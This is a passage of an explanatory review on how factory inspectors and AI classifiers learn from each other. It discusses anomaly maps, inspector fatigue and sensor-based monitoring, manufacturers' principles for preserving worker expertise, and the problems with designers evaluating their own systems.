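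An inspector could learn different things from the two kinds of map. The first kind describes the classifier, including its mistakes. If the classifier has learned to associate glare with defects, the map will highlight glare. The second kind describes the part more directly, because it shows how the part differs from the others. But it may highlight a harmless speck of dust because it is unusual, and miss a flaw that affects the whole batch. With either map, the inspector has to judge whether the highlighted patch is a defect.

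The maps also have uses that don't involve inspectors. The project gave them to classifiers as an additional input, which substantially improved defect detection. Researchers can use them to choose queries. The team also developed models to predict how the maps should change over time to better match what people perceive.

Rožanec and colleagues report no test of whether inspectors became better at finding defects. Their overview lists these questions for further research: how people perceive the hints, how the tools affect trust, and what the tools are worth to a factory. The evidence from STAR is therefore about what the models learned, except for one finding about the people who labelled the images.

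An application outside inspection came closer to choosing examples for a person's benefit. An architecture that Rožanec and colleagues described in 2022 uses active learning, among other things, to recommend news articles to logistics staff who forecast demand. The articles are meant to inform staff about events that might affect demand and broaden their understanding of the field. A natural test would be whether staff still forecast better than before once the recommendations stop.

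### Why inspectors' accuracy fell

In STAR's labelling experiments, people became less accurate over time, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. This is plausible because, according to the overview, human vision works best in a varied world, while an inspector looks at the same product again and again.

Accuracy can also fall late in a session for reasons other than fatigue. In the income study, annotators were less accurate on late queries because those queries were harder. Inspectors may also change their standards during a session, for example by becoming more tolerant of small scratches after seeing many large ones. Showing some of the same images early and late, in a different order for each person, would rule out harder images as the cause. Comparing the types of error would help distinguish fatigue from a change in standards, since a tired inspector should miss more defects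 and also raise more false alarms, while a more tolerant one would mostly miss defects.

A break might help a tired inspector, but it wouldn't make a difficult query easier. An inspector whose standards have shifted may need to look at reference examples again.

In response, STAR proposed monitoring the inspectors. The project built "human digital twins", computer models of individual workers that combine data from wearable sensors with fixed personal characteristics. During inspection, the system suggests a break when it detects stress or fatigue. During labelling, it periodically gives the labels a confidence score based on the worker's estimated condition, and a model can take that score into account in training.

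*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a formula. A person's accuracy w depends on their workload so far, ρ. It rises during a warm-up period and later declines along an S-shaped curve. The probability of a wrong label is

η = 1 − w(ρ)

If an inspector's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% during a shift, the share of wrong labels quadruples. Software could use this curve to send the inspector fewer parts as the shift goes on. However, the curve comes from assumptions based on psychology, and the tests used simulated people. The method also assumes that people tire only from the cases they handle, but an inspector may also tire from spending an hour watching a machine and waiting for the next doubtful part.

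Sensor readings also measure accuracy only indirectly. An inspector's pulse may rise because the factory is hot, and a calm inspector may still make mistakes. Rožanec and colleagues say predicting label quality required some images with known answers, and suggest using synthetic ones. The software would generate pictures of good and defective parts, mix them in with the real ones and check the inspector's responses.

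The same images could be used to test whether inspectors learn. At the same point in each shift, the software could show some of these images without an anomaly map, as a small test during normal work. Telling 85% accuracy from 90% takes about 680 images before and 680 after, or 34 per inspector at each stage in a group of 20. The factory would need a second group that inspected parts without the maps, to account for improvement from practice. The synthetic defects would also have to look real, or inspectors might just learn to recognise computer-generated pictures.

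### What manufacturers fear and want

Poor quality accounts for 10% to 15% of manufacturers' operating expenses, according to figures that Senoner and colleagues cite, so factories have a strong reason to automate inspection. Some also worry about what they might lose. For *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) spent two years working with manufacturers and technology providers on a project covering the automotive, aerospace and coating industries. From workshops, interviews and earlier research, they drew up ten principles for protecting what they call human potential, meaning workers' ability to apply their expertise, adapt to new problems and help improve the process.

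| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Active human–AI engagement | Workers question the AI's decisions instead of assisting it passively |
| Transparent and trustworthy decisions | People can interpret the output, and both sides keep learning |
| Clear roles | Workers stay in control of the process |
| Less ergonomic strain | Automation takes over repetitive and tiring checks |
| Situational assistance | Recommendations fit the problem at hand |
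| Adaptive training | Training fits the user's level and avoids repeating explanations |
| Documenting and sharing knowledge | Findings remain available to people, not only to the AI |
| Capturing tacit knowledge | The firm records unwritten skill from daily work |
| AI-assisted pattern recognition | Workers can see patterns and causes behind defects |
| AI literacy and oversight | Workers understand what the AI does well and badly |

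The main fear is that workers will come to depend on automation and gradually lose the ability to question decisions, diagnose faults and solve problems. The paper gives no evidence that this had happened at the firms involved. Oppermann and colleagues call their principles "an initial, opportunistic sample", and some come from other publications, so the list doesn't show how many firms held each view. Firms that join a project about people in manufacturing may also be more concerned about their workers' skills than other firms are.

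Some of the principles could conflict. Automating repetitive checks reduces strain, but inspectors may also stay familiar with the product by doing those checks. The case report *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a production cell that checks motorised hoods for defects on the glass and runs electrical and motor tests. The manufacturer cut the operators at the final station from three to one. Eye tracking showed that operators looked at the component 82% less often during inspection. This reduced their visual workload, but an operator who rarely looks at the hoods has less opportunity to notice a new kind of defect. The cell's defect detector was only about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, so it still needed somebody who could recognise its mistakes.

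Oppermann and colleagues propose a design in which the AI monitors production continuously and workers examine parts when they get an alert or choose to take a look. Workers can confirm or reject the AI's label, add notes and look up earlier cases. When the AI is unsure, it could show similar cases that both the AI and inspectors have labelled. This needs careful testing, because people in the bee experiment copied more of the model's mistakes when it showed them similar pictures.

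Another part of the proposal may be more valuable for learning. Quality problems often appear later in production or after the product has left the factory, and the researchers want systems to bring this information back. An inspector could then learn that a part they passed failed three weeks later, a correct answer that doesn't depend on the inspector's judgment or the model's. The review of 74 experiments on people working with AI suggests that explanations are more useful when people also see such outcomes.

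None of this has been evaluated yet. Oppermann and colleagues presented early interface concepts and planned to build prototypes and assess them in real settings.

### When designers evaluate their own systems

A case report can show that something is possible, and the work on Fusion shows that experts can use such a program on real messages and that the classifier improves as they use it. Designers are also well placed to notice practical problems, because they know the system and watch people use it for a long time. An outside team running a short experiment might have missed how hard it is to record what an expert and a classifier have learned together.

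Showing that the system caused an expert to learn is much harder in a case report. Both experts in the hacker study used the software, so the study could not measure how much an expert would have learned from reading alone. Two people are also too few to rule out chance. If each had a 50% chance of improving through practice alone, both would improve one time in four.

Designers who evaluate their own system can favour it without meaning to, because they choose the task, decide when the software is ready and judge whether a later concept map is better than an earlier one. Researchers could reduce this risk by having outside specialists rate the maps without knowing which came first. An independent group could also repeat the study. Bar-Ilan University's *FUSION* announces an open-source version of the program, which would make replication easier.

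The classifier's final test should also be independent of the experts who trained it. Otherwise, a higher score may only mean that the experts and the classifier have come to agree. The test should use labels from people who have never seen the classifier's output or, better, evidence of what the forum users did.

Even without a comparison group, the records from such a system could be better evidence than a concept map. Suppose the expert had to label each message before seeing the classifier's answer. The researchers could then find each time the classifier's feedback pointed out a new clue, such as the use of escrow, and check whether the expert used that clue on later messages before seeing any feedback on them. If experts regularly began to use clues soon after the classifier introduced them, and rarely began to use others, practice would be a less convincing explanation. The researchers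 would still need outside evidence that the new clues were correct.

In the Gravity Spy project, volunteers from the public sort "glitches", bursts of noise in data from gravitational-wave detectors. A model sends the glitches it can classify confidently to beginners and the more ambiguous ones to experienced volunteers. This follows an idea from educational psychology called the zone of proximal development, the range of tasks that learners can manage with support but not yet alone. *Mutual Learning in Human-AI Interaction* (Østerlund, Crowston and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to learning between people and AI.

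According to the review *The future of hepatology*, volunteers who received this graded sequence reached 95% accuracy, compared with 60% in a control group. They also classified nearly twice as many glitches (228 against 121). The model learned from the volunteers too, because they corrected its errors and flagged unfamiliar kinds of glitch, which the project used to expand the training data. If each group was scored on the glitches it received, the 35-point difference would overstate the gain in skill, since the graded sequence starts with easy ones. Testing everyone on the same glitches would avoid this problem. The comparison also tested the order of examples rather than explanations, and the learners were volunteers, not professionals.

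Gravity Spy eases the conflict between what helps a model and what helps a beginner by reserving ambiguous cases for people who already have some skill, whereas uncertainty sampling would send them to everyone. This requires both beginners and experienced people, and an inspection station that has gone from three operators to one may have nobody to give the easy parts to.
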